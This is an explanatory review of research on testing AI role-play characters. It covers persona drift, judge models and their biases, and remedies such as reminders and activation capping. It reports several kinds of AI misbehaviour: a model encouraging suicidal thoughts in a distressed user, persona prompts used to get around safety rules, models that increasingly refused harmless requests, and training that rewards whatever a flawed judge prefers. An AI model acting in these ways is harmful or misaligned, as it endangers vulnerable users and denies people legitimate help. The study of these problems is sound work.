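Over time, the characters became more like the default assistant. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also ran each model without a persona, and the characters' Big Five traits moved away from their correct values and towards those of the plain model. By the last round, the researchers found 41% fewer word patterns that distinguished the characters from the plain models than at the start. In the early rounds, for example, "Magnificent" was typical of one model playing Gaston, the vain hunter from *Beauty and the Beast*, and "As an AI" was typical of the same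 model without a persona.

Some scores improve as the character fades, so if a model playing a villain becomes safer over a long conversation, the evaluator should check whether it is still in character. At first, models with a persona complied with more harmful requests than models without one, but the gap narrowed as the conversations went on. In the interviews, the models with a persona also began to refuse harmless requests more often. The model playing Mary Sibley, for example, at first answered in character when asked how to stage a massacre for a television show, but refused after 102 rounds.

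Larger models drifted less, but even the largest drifted significantly. These models date from 2025 or earlier. The conversations were longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a large collection of real chats. Most users of a general chatbot will never have one that long, but someone who talks to a companion chatbot every evening could within weeks.

### A worked drift calculation

Suppose an evaluator writes five questions that bring out Hester's manner and scores each reply from 0 to 3. The evaluator asks them in a fresh conversation, after 100 rounds of real conversation, and after meaningless filler text with the same length and number of turns. The same model without a profile answers them too, after its own conversation with the same user messages. These invented scores are averages over many replies:

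| What comes before the questions | Hester | Same model, no profile |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Filler text | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Real conversation | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The total loss has two parts:

total loss = 2.8 − 1.8 = 1.0

loss from length alone = 2.8 − 2.6 = 0.2

loss from the content of the conversation = 2.6 − 1.8 = 0.8

The scores without a profile show how much of the persona is left. Even a plain assistant is sometimes brief, so it gets 0.8. Hester started 2.0 points above it and finished 1.0 above it:

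share of the persona left = (1.8 − 0.8) / (2.8 − 0.8) = 50%

The evaluator also needs to know how much the scores vary by chance. If two fresh conversations often differ by 0.3, the loss of 0.2 from length alone may be noise, but the loss of 0.8 probably isn't.

A single measurement late in the conversation can't show when the character was lost. Hester might have lost a little of her character in every round, or lost it all in the first ten rounds and then stayed the same. A developer would need to keep reminding the model if the loss was gradual, but fix the opening if it happened early, so the evaluator should measure at several points.

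### Losing the character or forgetting the conversation

In a long conversation, a model can forget earlier events or lose its character, and a single consistency score would not distinguish between these failures. Suppose a model plays Hester, who refuses to board steamers and has hurt her leg in a fall on the tower stairs. After a hundred rounds, the user says, "The steamer could take you to a doctor about that leg." If Hester answers, "What leg? And I'll not board a steamer," the model has kept her character but forgotten the fall. If she answers, "Yes, those tower stairs on Tuesday! A steamer is a wonderful idea," it has remembered the fall but lost her character. Better notes on the conversation might fix the first failure but would do little for the second.

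*Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) distinguishes recalling an identity from enacting it. A model recalls Hester's identity if it can report that she distrusts steamships. It enacts her identity if it applies her values to a new decision without copying the profile's wording. At each point, the evaluator therefore needs to ask a question about the conversation, a question about the profile, and a question that calls for a choice the profile doesn't mention.

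ANCHOR, a test of companion chatbots in *Best Friends, Not Forever* (2026), scores persona and memory of the shared history separately. It covers 2,008 artificial conversations, with 27 personas, four models, nine schedules of contact and three memory settings. The persona test combines a 102-item questionnaire with judgements of individual turns, while the memory test uses 110 questions about how the conversations developed.

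On average, the models answered only 44.4% of the memory questions correctly. On questions about the user's state, they did little better than guessing among four options. No model reliably preserved either the persona or the history, and no memory setting consistently fixed this.

The questionnaire results also differed from the turn-by-turn judgements and depended on who or what did the scoring. Perhaps the questionnaire reminded the models of their profiles. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies with the same pattern, in which models described their personas consistently when asked but showed less and less of them in open conversation.

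This may help explain a more encouraging result from ANIMASK, a test where models take over characters partway through a story. Zhang and colleagues found that, for all six models, the characters' scores for knowledge, relationships and traits typically showed no downward trend over a whole story. When the researchers removed the profile, the models at first inferred the character from the story, then gradually departed from that character. So a profile can keep a model in character for a long time. But a story gives the character more to do than a request for a shortbread recipe does, and these scores came from interviews.

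Direct questions can reveal drift, as Luz de Araujo and colleagues showed with personality interviews, but they overestimate consistency too much to be used alone. Memory questions have a similar weakness. *RealCompanion* (2026) points out that a question indicates what to look up, so it can't test whether the model can identify when a memory is relevant. For example, Hester might answer every question about the wedding correctly but never ask the user how it went.

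### Drift from the default assistant

A model with no assigned character still has a default one, the helpful assistant that its developer trained it to be. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this character survives long coding sessions, which can last for hours. They collected 57 real sessions, copied each one at intervals and asked the model in each copy questions unrelated to the coding. For example, a model asked for its favourite programming language might say in a new chat that it has no preferences, but name Python after a long session.

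A judge model scored how assistant-like each reply was, from 0 to 3. The drift gap was the score after filler text minus the score after the real session (0.8 in Hester's example). The researchers tested 23 models on one session with 1,242 user turns, and 17 had a gap of at least 0.30. In a September 2026 extension to newer models, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, while GPT-6 had almost none.

Across the 57 sessions, the drift was present at the first measurement and did not grow. Coding tools often replace older parts of a long session with a summary. This step, called compaction, did little to reset the model, as the average gap changed by only 0.03 points over 169 compactions.

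The size of the drift is uncertain. Over the full set of sessions, the main judge found an average gap of 0.165, but other judges disagreed even about whether the average was above or below zero. The judges agreed more closely on which models drifted more. The models almost always identified themselves correctly, so the change was in their manner and stated preferences. All 23 models in the comparison continued a session that Claude had written, so the problem of borrowed histories applies here too.

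### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the default assistant character inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used the models' activations, the lists of numbers a model computes for each piece of text, to find a direction that separates the assistant from other characters.

1. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions under five different prompts for each role, giving 1,200 replies per role.
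2. A judge model removed the replies that didn't express the role.
3. They averaged the activations over the remaining replies for each role, and did the same for the model's ordinary replies as an assistant.
4. They subtracted the average over the roles from the assistant's average:

Assistant Axis = average activations as the assistant − average activations over all the roles

A reply's position along this direction shows how close the model is to its default character. Roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant lie near the assistant's end, while roles such as bard and ghost lie far from it. The researchers also looked for the direction along which the roles differ most, without using the assistant's replies, and found nearly the same one. This makes it less likely that the original direction is just a product of how they defined it.

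Pushing the activations slightly away from the assistant's end made the models more willing to fully become another character. Pushing them further often produced a mystical, theatrical style.

Conversations moved the models along the axis too. Coding, how-to questions and other bounded tasks kept the models near the assistant's end. The models moved away from that end when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed them to reflect on how they work. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama drifted so far that it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

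### Two drifts in opposite directions

Hester drifts towards the assistant, while the models in Lu and colleagues' study drift away from it. Evidence about one drift therefore doesn't establish how large the other is, and a remedy for one could make the other worse.

The findings fit together in one respect, since tasks kept Lu and colleagues' models close to the assistant persona and made Luz de Araujo and colleagues' characters fade faster. Perhaps a task, such as a request for a recipe, draws a model towards the assistant persona whatever persona it starts with. That would explain why Hester is at more risk of losing character while planning a wedding meal than while talking about her son. The studies used different models and measures, so this is a hypothesis to test.

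ContextEcho found that models became less assistant-like after coding, the kind of work that kept Lu and colleagues' models near their default. But ContextEcho's sessions were much longer, and a stated preference for Python may have little to do with a model's position on the axis. Ding and colleagues steered a model's activations along one direction, but this did not restore its behavioural score. ContextEcho also can't show whether Hester's character would last through a coding session, because it counts personal preferences as drift and Hester should have them.

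The axis could still help an evaluator who has access to a model's activations. If Hester's replies moved steadily towards the assistant's end, that would be an early warning. But staying away from that end wouldn't prove that she was still Hester, because a different persona, such as a pirate, might be just as far from it.

### Reminding the model who it is

Before trying a remedy, a developer should check that the model still receives the profile, because software that resumes an old session may leave it out. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026), a test of long-running AI agents, supplying the persona in the system instructions on every turn prevented failure in all 20 trials. Increasing the number of repeated exchanges from 1 to 15 did not make failure more likely, so the missing persona mattered more than repetition. Leaving it out didn't always cause a failure,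 because a conversation that contained enough of the persona could sometimes maintain the character. An agent could also behave like its persona again without identifying as it, so a developer testing a repair should check who the agent says it is.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that characters faded even when the profile stayed in the system message throughout. Leins and colleagues tested whether reminders help. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played students with moderate or severe ADHD who told a friend about their school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 messages, half of them from the student. After every four messages, four judge models rated the student's symptoms on a clinical scale from 0 to 54.

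Some students got reminders on a fixed schedule, and others got them when their score moved too far from its starting point. The reminder was the full persona, a two-sentence prompt to remember it, or a specific correction from another model that compared the student's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start. The last column shows how much each remedy slowed the decline after the second rating, when reminders could begin to work.

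| Reminder | First score | Last score | Decline slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | not applicable |
| Short prompt, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short prompt, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Without reminders, the students lost most of their symptoms within 28 messages. Waiting for drift before sending a reminder worked no better overall than sending reminders on a fixed schedule, so a developer can use the schedule, which is simpler. The reminder's content mattered more than its timing. The full persona worked somewhat better than the short prompt, and the specific correction worked best.

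The 87% figure overstates the benefit of the specific correction. The model that wrote the corrections saw the judges' ratings on the same 18 symptoms that made up the final score, so it could target exactly what the judges would rate. The students who received corrections still lost 7.7 points. Their estimated decline after the second rating was only 0.32 points per step, or 1.6 over five steps, so most of the loss probably came before the first correction. An earlier reminder might have prevented some of it.

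Each reminder applied only to the student's next reply, and its effect seems to have been brief. On the fixed schedule, scores stayed roughly level over steps that included a reminder and fell by about five points over steps that didn't, although that fall includes the early drop before any reminders.

*AI YOU Town* (2026) tested a similar remedy, periodically refreshing a summary of the character's memory and persona. On Luz de Araujo and colleagues' test, this raised the style score by 0.91 points and the knowledge score by 0.85. The researchers also had seven characters play Werewolf, a game of accusation and bluff, for 100 turns. Refreshing reduced personality drift in three of the four models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had drifted very little, did slightly worse.

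A reminder can also work for reasons unrelated to the character. Ding and colleagues restored the assistant's manner in nearly all their models with one short exchange, which told the model that it was an AI and had no aesthetic preferences. The exchange also raised the scores of models that had hardly drifted. On tests of whether replies followed a required format, an exchange that didn't mention the persona worked just as well. To find out whether a reminder works because of what it says about Hester, a developer should compare it with an equally long reminder about something else.

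### Checks before replying and limits inside the model

*BRIDGE*, a 2026 system for long role-play, checks the character before each reply by reconciling its behaviour, intentions and memories. It gives the example of a forgetful detective who suddenly recalls a vivid childhood memory. This check could also catch a Hester who says she can hardly walk and then offers to run to the harbour. But all three can agree with each other and still be wrong. If Hester has been cheerful for fifty rounds, her memories may support another cheerful reply, so the check also needs to include the original profile.

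Other remedies change how the model works internally. Li and colleagues' method, split-softmax, reserves a minimum share of attention for the system prompt, where developers usually put the profile. This addresses the suspected cause directly, but developers can't use it on commercial models whose internals are closed to them.

Lu and colleagues limit the activations themselves with a method called activation capping. It intervenes only when the model moves too far from the assistant's end of the Assistant Axis, and pulls it back to its normal range. The method reduced harmful and bizarre replies without making the models less capable. It also protected them against prompts that use a persona to get around safety rules.

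The cap is useful for an assistant talking to someone in distress, but it could pull Hester towards the character she is already in danger of becoming. To stabilise her, a developer would need to find Hester's normal range of activations and keep the model within it. Even that could make her too rigid, since she should sound different when she is frightened.

### Allowing the character to grow

Some changes are faithful to the character, such as Hester's new trust in steamships after one rescues Daniel. Growth like this is hard to distinguish from drift when both move her away from the profile.

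One solution is to write the permitted changes into the profile. *Deep Persona* (2026) divides a conversation into stages, such as guarded, cooperative and reflective, and specifies what moves the character from one to the next, which might be something the user does or the number of turns. For example, a simulated patient could start talking about drinking only after the medical student has asked without judgement. An evaluator can then fail a patient who opens up too early or never does.

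General ratings are too coarse to show whether a persona has changed as intended. *Emergi-PersonaOS* (2026) updates a persona through numbered versions. Its replies were rated 4.48 on average, compared with 4.45 when the persona stayed fixed, so the study also tested whether the character's behaviour reflected each revision.

For Hester, the evaluator could run two conversations of the same length, include the rescue in only one, and ask the same questions at the end of both.

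| What the question tests | Without the rescue | With the rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Her view of steamships | Still distrusts them | Begins to trust them |
| Her manner of speech | Short and dry | Short and dry |
| Daniel's trade | Cod fisherman | Cod fisherman |

If Hester warms to steamships in both conversations, the rescue didn't cause the change, and she has probably drifted. If she changes her mind only after the rescue but also starts to gush, the change of mind is growth and the gushing is drift.

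Persuasion is harder to classify. A user might spend thirty messages telling Hester that steamers are safe until she agrees to board one. A stubborn woman could eventually give way, but so could a model that tends to agree with its users. The evaluator should decide before the test which arguments would change her mind, then send the same number of messages using arguments that shouldn't.

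## Scoring the answers

A user asks Hester whether Friday will be fine, and she says, "Glass is falling. Radio might know more." To grade that reply, evaluators can train people to score it, give a general language model a written rubric, or train a smaller model to imitate people's scores. Researchers check these judge models against human scores, but human scoring is slow. Annotators needed about an hour per sample for *EvolvingWorld* (2026), which tests characters over several scenes. Judge models are faster but not always cheap. In a file-conversion test in *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), running the judge cost more than twice as much as converting the files.

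### How people scored CharacterBench

Every rater first completed a tutorial with 100 practice samples from each dimension, and Zhou and colleagues gave feedback on the results. Two raters then scored each reply. If they disagreed, a third scored it and discussed it with them until they reached a consensus. Inspectors checked 150 random samples from each batch of work, had the raters revise their scores, and checked again until 95% passed.

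This process makes the grades consistent, which helps a model learn from them, but it also makes the raters more alike. If the inspectors think Hester's "Never you mind" deserves a 2 for memory, raters who would have given it a 4 eventually stop doing so. This does little harm to the memory grades, since the rubric settles most cases, but the engagement grades may reflect the inspectors' taste more than the public's. Consensus grades also don't show how often the first two raters disagreed, which an evaluator needs to know when deciding how much agreement to expect from a judge model.

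Zhou and colleagues built the benchmark in Chinese and had GPT-4o translate it into English, so the grades in the English version appear to have been given to the original Chinese replies. Reviewers approved about 97% of the translations they sampled. But a faithful translation can still read more stiffly or more smoothly than the original, so the English grades for human-likeness are less reliable than those for memory.

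Raters can also compare replies instead of grading them. In *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2025), annotators ranked five replies to the same message, so nobody had to decide what a score of 3 means. Even experienced annotators found it hard to rank all five. For uncertain cases, several experts chose only the best and worst replies, and discarded the case if they couldn't decide. A ranking is useful for training, but it can't show whether even the best of the five replies portrays Hester well.

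### A judge trained on human scores

CharacterJudge is Zhou and colleagues' substitute for human raters. They trained Qwen2-7B-Chat, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on 19,609 of the scored samples. For each sample, the model receives the profile, the conversation, the reply, instructions for the dimension and, on a sparse dimension, the target. It learns to produce the score that people gave. Once trained, it scores each reply ten times, and the most common score becomes the final one, so if Hester's reply gets seven 3s, two 4s and a 2, its final score is 3.

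The researchers compared CharacterJudge's scores with human scores on 3,250 samples kept out of its training. The correlation averaged 0.68 in Chinese and 0.64 in English, where 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall exactly in step and 0 means they have no such relation. GLM-4, the best of the general judges, averaged 0.48 and 0.47 when it also received the target. The table gives some of the Chinese results.

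| Dimension | GLM-4 with target | CharacterJudge | CharacterJudge without target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact accuracy | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Memory consistency | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Boundary consistency | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Emotional self-regulation | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Empathetic responsiveness | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Engagement | 0.30 | 0.58 | not applicable |
| Human-likeness | 0.21 | 0.52 | not applicable |

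Without the target, GLM-4's correlation for memory was 0.54, higher than CharacterJudge's, and the target raised it only to 0.62. GLM-4 is a larger model and was prompted to reason before scoring, so it could probably find Hester's line about the tower stairs without the target. A small judge needs the target much more than a large one does. In *RAVEL* (2026), which tests judges of written texts, a good reference text likewise improved the judge's agreement with people's preferences more than any other part of the prompt.

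Voting helped CharacterJudge less than the target did. With a single score instead of ten, its average fell from 0.68 to 0.64 in Chinese and from 0.64 to 0.60 in English. Voting reduces random errors, but if the judge always mistakes "Radio might know more" for period speech, all ten votes will be wrong.

CharacterJudge did as well with characters absent from its training data (0.68) as with familiar ones (0.67), which is good evidence that it isn't just relying on memorised profiles. The result is weaker evidence of how well it judges replies from unfamiliar models, because the same seven models wrote the replies in both sets. Zhou and colleagues then used it to score 18 models, 11 of which had contributed nothing to its training.

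In *CharacterEval*, Tu, Fan and colleagues (2024) trained a judge called CharacterRM on human scores and found that it agreed with people better than GPT-4 did. Ding and colleagues later gave CharacterRM and many other judges pairs of replies and counted how often each judge chose the reply that people preferred, a test on which guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | All tasks | Role consistency only |
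|---|---|---|
| RoleRM (trained by Ding and colleagues) | 88.3% | 80.3% |
| GPT-4o | 69.1% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5 | 67.6% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 65.2% | 65.5% |
| CharacterRM | 61.1% | 56.3% |

CharacterRM lost its advantage outside its own benchmark, perhaps partly because it was trained on Chinese dialogues and much of the new test draws on English sources. RoleRM scored high, but its training and test items, though different, came partly from the same collections, so the score doesn't show how well it would do on someone else's test.

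The general judges' results are worse than they look because the test excluded most close calls. Ding and colleagues kept a pair only if one reply was better in at least one respect and no worse in any other. GPT-5 still chose the worse reply in about a third of the pairs.

### What a correlation of 0.52 leaves unexplained

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of scores that the other can account for. On human-likeness, the correlation between CharacterJudge's grades and people's grades is 0.52, so the judge's grades can account for 27% of the variation in people's grades (0.52² = 0.27) and leave almost three quarters unexplained.

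Suppose human grades typically lie one point from their average. Guessing the average for every reply will then typically miss by one point, while the best prediction from the judge's score will typically miss by √(1 − *r*²) points, where *r* is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human grades. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the judge will put two random replies in the same order as people with probability 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

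| Dimension | Correlation | Typical miss, in points | Pairs in the same order as people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 0.52 | 0.85 | 67% |
| Memory consistency | 0.80 | 0.60 | 80% |
| Fact accuracy | 0.92 | 0.39 | 87% |

On human-likeness, CharacterJudge is only 15% better than random guessing. If a developer tries two versions of a line for Hester and CharacterJudge ranks one higher, people would prefer the other about a third of the time.

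An average over many replies is more reliable than a single grade because random errors cancel out. Each model wrote 250 replies per dimension, which helps to explain how CharacterBench could rank models much as people did despite its noisy judge. Averaging doesn't remove systematic errors, so a judge that marks down one model's punctuation in every reply will still give that model too low an average.

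Some of the unexplained variation comes from disagreement between people. Two people may disagree about whether Hester sounds human, and no judge can match both. A correlation can also miss a judge's errors, because it ignores the overall level of the scores. A judge that scores every reply exactly one point too high still correlates perfectly with people's scores.

### Can a judge tell who is speaking?

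*PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges could identify a speaker, a more basic task than grading. A judge saw two turns of dialogue by human writers and was told who spoke first. It then had to pick the second speaker from four candidates with detailed profiles, or five in one part of the test. The wrong candidates had profiles similar to the right one. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly 68.8% of the time, while 20 people averaged 90.8%.

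In one item, Harry Potter wonders why Ron doesn't understand him, and the reply tells "Harry" that he is getting obsessed with Malfoy. A later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Hermione a 75% chance of being the speaker and Ron 10%, because the measured tone seemed more like hers, but it didn't account for who was talking to whom.

The gap between people and models is real, but 31% isn't the error rate to expect in ordinary use. To keep the test hard, the researchers discarded replies of under 25 tokens and any item in which the model Qwen-max gave the right speaker more than a 50% chance. This left roughly a quarter of the original 110,000 items. The judge also read only two turns, which gave it far less evidence than a long conversation with Hester would.

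People and models didn't answer the same set of questions. The human participants got 50 items that another model, DeepSeek-R1, had answered confidently but wrongly. This probably makes the comparison harder on the people, as the researchers argue, but it also selects cases where a model missed something plain to a human reader. A few items are flawed. One printed example marks Tywin Lannister as the right answer, but its explanation supports his son Tyrion. Such errors can't have been common in the human test, since people scored 91%.

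A stronger objection to PersonaEval is that a judge normally knows who is speaking. Grading a persona still requires a similar skill, since a judge that can't tell Ron's reply from Hermione's may not notice when a model makes Ron talk like Hermione. PersonaEval is best read as a test of that skill under difficult conditions.

Two models with extra training in role-play were worse judges than the general models they came from, so being good at role-play doesn't necessarily make a model good at judging it. Including a few worked examples in the prompt improved the judging, but voting hardly helped. Models that reason before answering were much better judges. DeepSeek-R1 scored 64.8%, against 43.4% for DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly.

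### Closer agreement in 2026

On some tasks, newer judge models agree with people almost as closely as people agree with each other. In the DualMem study of characters' memories, Zhang and colleagues had two people and GPT-5.1 score replies to 200 questions. GPT-5.1's scores correlated with the two people's scores at 0.82 and 0.84, while the two people's scores correlated with each other at 0.88.

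These figures can't be compared directly with CharacterJudge's 0.68, because a correlation depends on the replies as well as the judge. It rises when the sample contains more replies that are plainly good or plainly bad.

As another check, Zhang and colleagues report more than 99% agreement between GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares the two judges' average scores, not their scores for each reply. The averages all lie between 3.3 and 4.4, so the same calculation would give 89% agreement between the scores for characters with no stored notes and those for characters with the best system, even though the study's main finding is that these differ.

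In EvolvingWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged pairs of models and chose the same model as the majority of three people in 90% to 100% of cases, depending on which quality of the character was being compared. Some of these choices were probably easy, since one pair was Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

Agreement also varies with the question. Luz de Araujo and colleagues, in their study of long conversations, checked their judge against one author on 50 items for each of five tasks. Kappa measures agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

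| What the judge assessed | Exact agreement | Other measure |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model refused a request | 98% | kappa 0.96 |
| Replies to instructions specific to the role | 72% | kappa 0.44 |
| Quality of the dialogue, from 1 to 5 | 64% | 94% within one point |
| Big Five personality | 62% | 88% within one point |
| Replies to general instructions | 58% | kappa 0.12 |

The lowest figure partly reflects cases where several replies were equally good. The figure for dialogue quality matters more to someone testing Hester. If the judge is often off by one point, a drop of half a point in a single conversation means very little.

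### Overall ratings, deductions and checklists

A judge can give a whole conversation one grade or, as in Moral RolePlay, subtract points for particular faults. Deductions show which line was faulty, such as Hester's remark about the radio.

*TRACE Bench* (2026), from Kuaishou GameMind Lab, turns each profile into a checklist. A language model plays the user, steers the conversation towards untested items, and marks each item completed or failed, citing the lines that support each mark. Hester's checklist might include her distrust of steamships, her son's trade and her habit of speaking in short sentences.

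The researchers also applied such checklists to 95 published conversations, each 102 messages long, in which nobody had steered the discussion toward the checklist items. Only 74% of the items came up. The original judge gave one conversation an average score of 99.5, although the conversation touched on only five of the character's nine items and never reached her Mafia secrets, so the judge had graded qualities for which it had no evidence. When the checklist guided the conversation, 99.9% of the items came up within 65 messages, and the number of failures found rose from 24 to 185.

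To test the marking, seven people reviewed 600 items, and the model's verdict matched the majority 93% of the time. That figure needs a baseline, because most items are completed. The 26 models in the benchmark completed 85% of them on average, so a judge that marked everything as completed would have matched people in roughly 85% of cases. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

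If the judge model and the people each marked 85% of items as completed, they would agree by chance on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of them. Their observed agreement of 93% then gives a kappa of (0.93 − 0.745) / 0.255, or about 0.73. The seven people's agreement with one another was also 0.73, so the judge was probably about as reliable as a single person, though a majority is easier to match than an individual.

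Once an item has failed, later good behaviour can't restore it. This suits a simulated patient, but it penalises long conversations. If Hester has a 1% chance of rambling in any reply, she will fail the item on short sentences in 10% of ten-reply conversations and 39% of fifty-reply conversations. An evaluator who uses strict failure should therefore give every model a similar number of turns.

Deducting points for faults can also favour dull replies. A Hester who says "Aye" to everything breaks no rule, so she could score higher than a vivid Hester who makes one mistake, such as mentioning a radio. The Kuaishou researchers acknowledge that a model can satisfy a checklist and still be flat. Deductions or checklists therefore suit memory, knowledge and fidelity to the profile, while believability needs an overall rating or a comparison between two replies.

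### Biases to expect

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) described three biases that researchers still look for. A judge may favour a reply because of its position, because of its length, or because the judge wrote it. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) adds others, including a preference for polite or emotional wording and for answers that cite an authority. Several of these biases put a character like Hester at a disadvantage.

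| Bias | How it could distort Hester's score |
|---|---|
| Position | Her reply wins when the judge sees it first and loses when it comes second |
| Length | "Loud. Lamp stayed lit" loses to a paragraph about the storm |
| Tone | A gushing reply beats a dry one |
| Authority | "The Lighthouse Board's own tables say so" passes without a check |
| Self-preference | A judge favours the Hester that its own model family wrote |
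| Leniency | The judge isn't sure when radio began, so it lets the line pass |

*Judging the Judges* (2024) estimated judges' leniency with a simple model. A judge reaches the right verdict with probability *c*, and otherwise calls the answer correct with probability *p*. It therefore passes a wrong answer with probability (1 − *c*) × *p*. For Llama 2 70B, *c* was 0.66 and *p* was 0.99, so about 34% of wrong answers would get through. For JudgeLM-7B, the figures were 0.68 and 0.19, so about 6% would. The two judges were right about equally often, but Llama 2 70B tended to pass wrong answers while JudgeLM-7B tended to fail right ones. These are old models, but the example shows why an evaluator should count false passes and false failures separately.

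The prompt should also ask the judge for its evidence before its score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a study of judges that review computer code, found that when a judge gives its score first, it then makes up reasons to fit that score.

Judges can also be unstable. In *Beyond Leaderboards*, one judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of items when given them again, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) argues that a stable judge isn't necessarily a good one. Its nine human raters had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another, so disagreement among them could hardly explain the judges' errors.

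Another error, particular to role-play, is to credit or blame the model for words it didn't write. An early version of TRACE Bench began each conversation with a fixed opening that included a line for the character. In 19% of the items settled in the first round, the judge's only evidence was that opening. Another 18% rested on no identifiable line. The researchers removed the opening. Evaluators who must keep one, as with CharacterBench's borrowed histories, should clearly mark which reply the judge is to score.

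### Using a judge to train the character

Researchers can also use a judge's scores to train a model to play characters better. Zhou and colleagues tried this with CharacterGLM-6B, a small role-playing model. They first trained it on the best replies in their data. Then they had it write several replies to each message, used CharacterJudge to pick out good and bad ones, and used pairs of these replies for preference training.

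Ten people then talked with two characters each for 20 turns, choosing between two models' replies at every turn.

| Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on best replies, against the original | 38.4% | 22.9% | 38.7% |
| After preference training, against the original | 42.2% | 23.5% | 34.3% |
| After preference training, against trained on best replies | 43.4% | 21.7% | 34.9% |

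Training the model to copy the best replies didn't help, but training it on pairs of good and bad replies helped a little. The evidence for this improvement is modest. With about 400 turns, a gap as large as 42.2% against 34.3% would occur by chance about once in 15 tries, and turns from the same conversation aren't fully independent. The test's great strength is that people chose the winners. If CharacterJudge had chosen them, a model that had only learned to write replies CharacterJudge scores highly would have seemed better at playing a character.

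A judge's errors matter more in training than in testing, because the model learns to produce whatever the judge wrongly rewards. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026), which describes training a model on factual questions, warns that weaker judges may accept very long wrong answers, so that the model learns to write them. Similarly, a judge that favours warm replies could make Hester effusive. The model can also improve on what the judge assesses while getting worse on what it doesn't. For example, Song and colleagues' training on single replies made characters develop less accurately over a story.

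Fixed rules can limit the damage. Zhong, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games*, trained models to play suspects and detectives. A judge model scored their conversation, but part of the reward depended on whom they chose to question:

reward = *γ* × judge's score + (1 − *γ*) × choice score

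Here *γ* is a weight between 0 and 1. The choice score is 1 for questioning the murder suspect, 0.5 for questioning another player and 0 for questioning oneself, so better wording can't raise it. For questions with a known answer, the model got no points unless its answer was correct enough, so it couldn't gain points for neat formatting alone.

### Checking a judge before trusting it

An evaluator can check a judge in a few days with a few hundred replies. The check should use the same profiles, language and kinds of message as the real test, because a judge that works on one set may fail on another.

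1. **Collect the replies.** Take about 200 for each important dimension, from several models, and include bad ones. With 200 replies, a measured agreement of 85% is uncertain by about five percentage points either way.
2. **Have two people score them separately.** Record how often they agree before they discuss anything. If they often disagree about whether Hester sounds human, the rubric needs work, and no judge can fix it.
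3. **Run the judge on the same replies.** Give it the target for sparse dimensions and ask for evidence before the score. Use a model from a different family from those under test.
4. **Compare the scores on each dimension.** The judge should agree with each person about as well as the two people agree with each other. Check the average level as well as the correlation, and compare pass rates with those of a judge that passes everything.
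5. **Compare the errors for each model and type of character.** If the judge is half a point too generous to one model and accurate on another, it will rank them wrongly. The same applies if it is harsher on villains than people are.
6. **Plant changes with a known answer.** Add a radio to a good reply, change the day of Hester's fall, or make her gush, and the score should fall. Swap the order of two replies, or pad a talkative character's reply with empty sentences, and the preference should stay the same.
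7. **Repeat the run, then try a second judge.** If verdicts change between runs, take a vote. If two judges rank the models differently, as can happen when a result depends on the evaluator (ANCHOR is an example), have people score the replies on which the judges disagree.
8. **Keep some human scoring in the real test.** People should review a random sample of replies each time, and the evaluator should repeat the whole check whenever the judge model, its prompt or the rubric changes. If the judge's scores have trained the character, people or a judge that played no part in the training should decide whether it has improved.

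## Reading the scores across dimensions

CharacterBench uses different grading scales and different kinds of question for morality and believability. If a developer tests Hester on it and gets 4.8 out of 5 for morality and 3.4 for believability, the gap may not mean that the model is excellent at staying decent and mediocre at sounding like a person.

### CharacterBench's results in 2024

Zhou and colleagues used CharacterJudge to score 18 models in Chinese and 17 of them in English. The table shows the range of scores for each aspect across both languages.

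| Aspect | Lowest | Highest | Model with the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 4.49 | 4.90 | Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B |
| Memory | 3.22 | 4.31 | Qwen1.5-14B |
| Attributes and behaviour | 3.17 | 4.12 | Claude 3 Opus |
| Believability | 2.06 | 3.70 | GPT-3.5 |
| Knowledge | 2.74 | 3.52 | Baichuan-NPC |
| Emotion | 2.67 | 3.39 | Claude 3 Opus |

Every model scored highest on morality. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models reliably give safe replies, could improve on memory and on following the profile, and still struggle with natural emotional exchanges.

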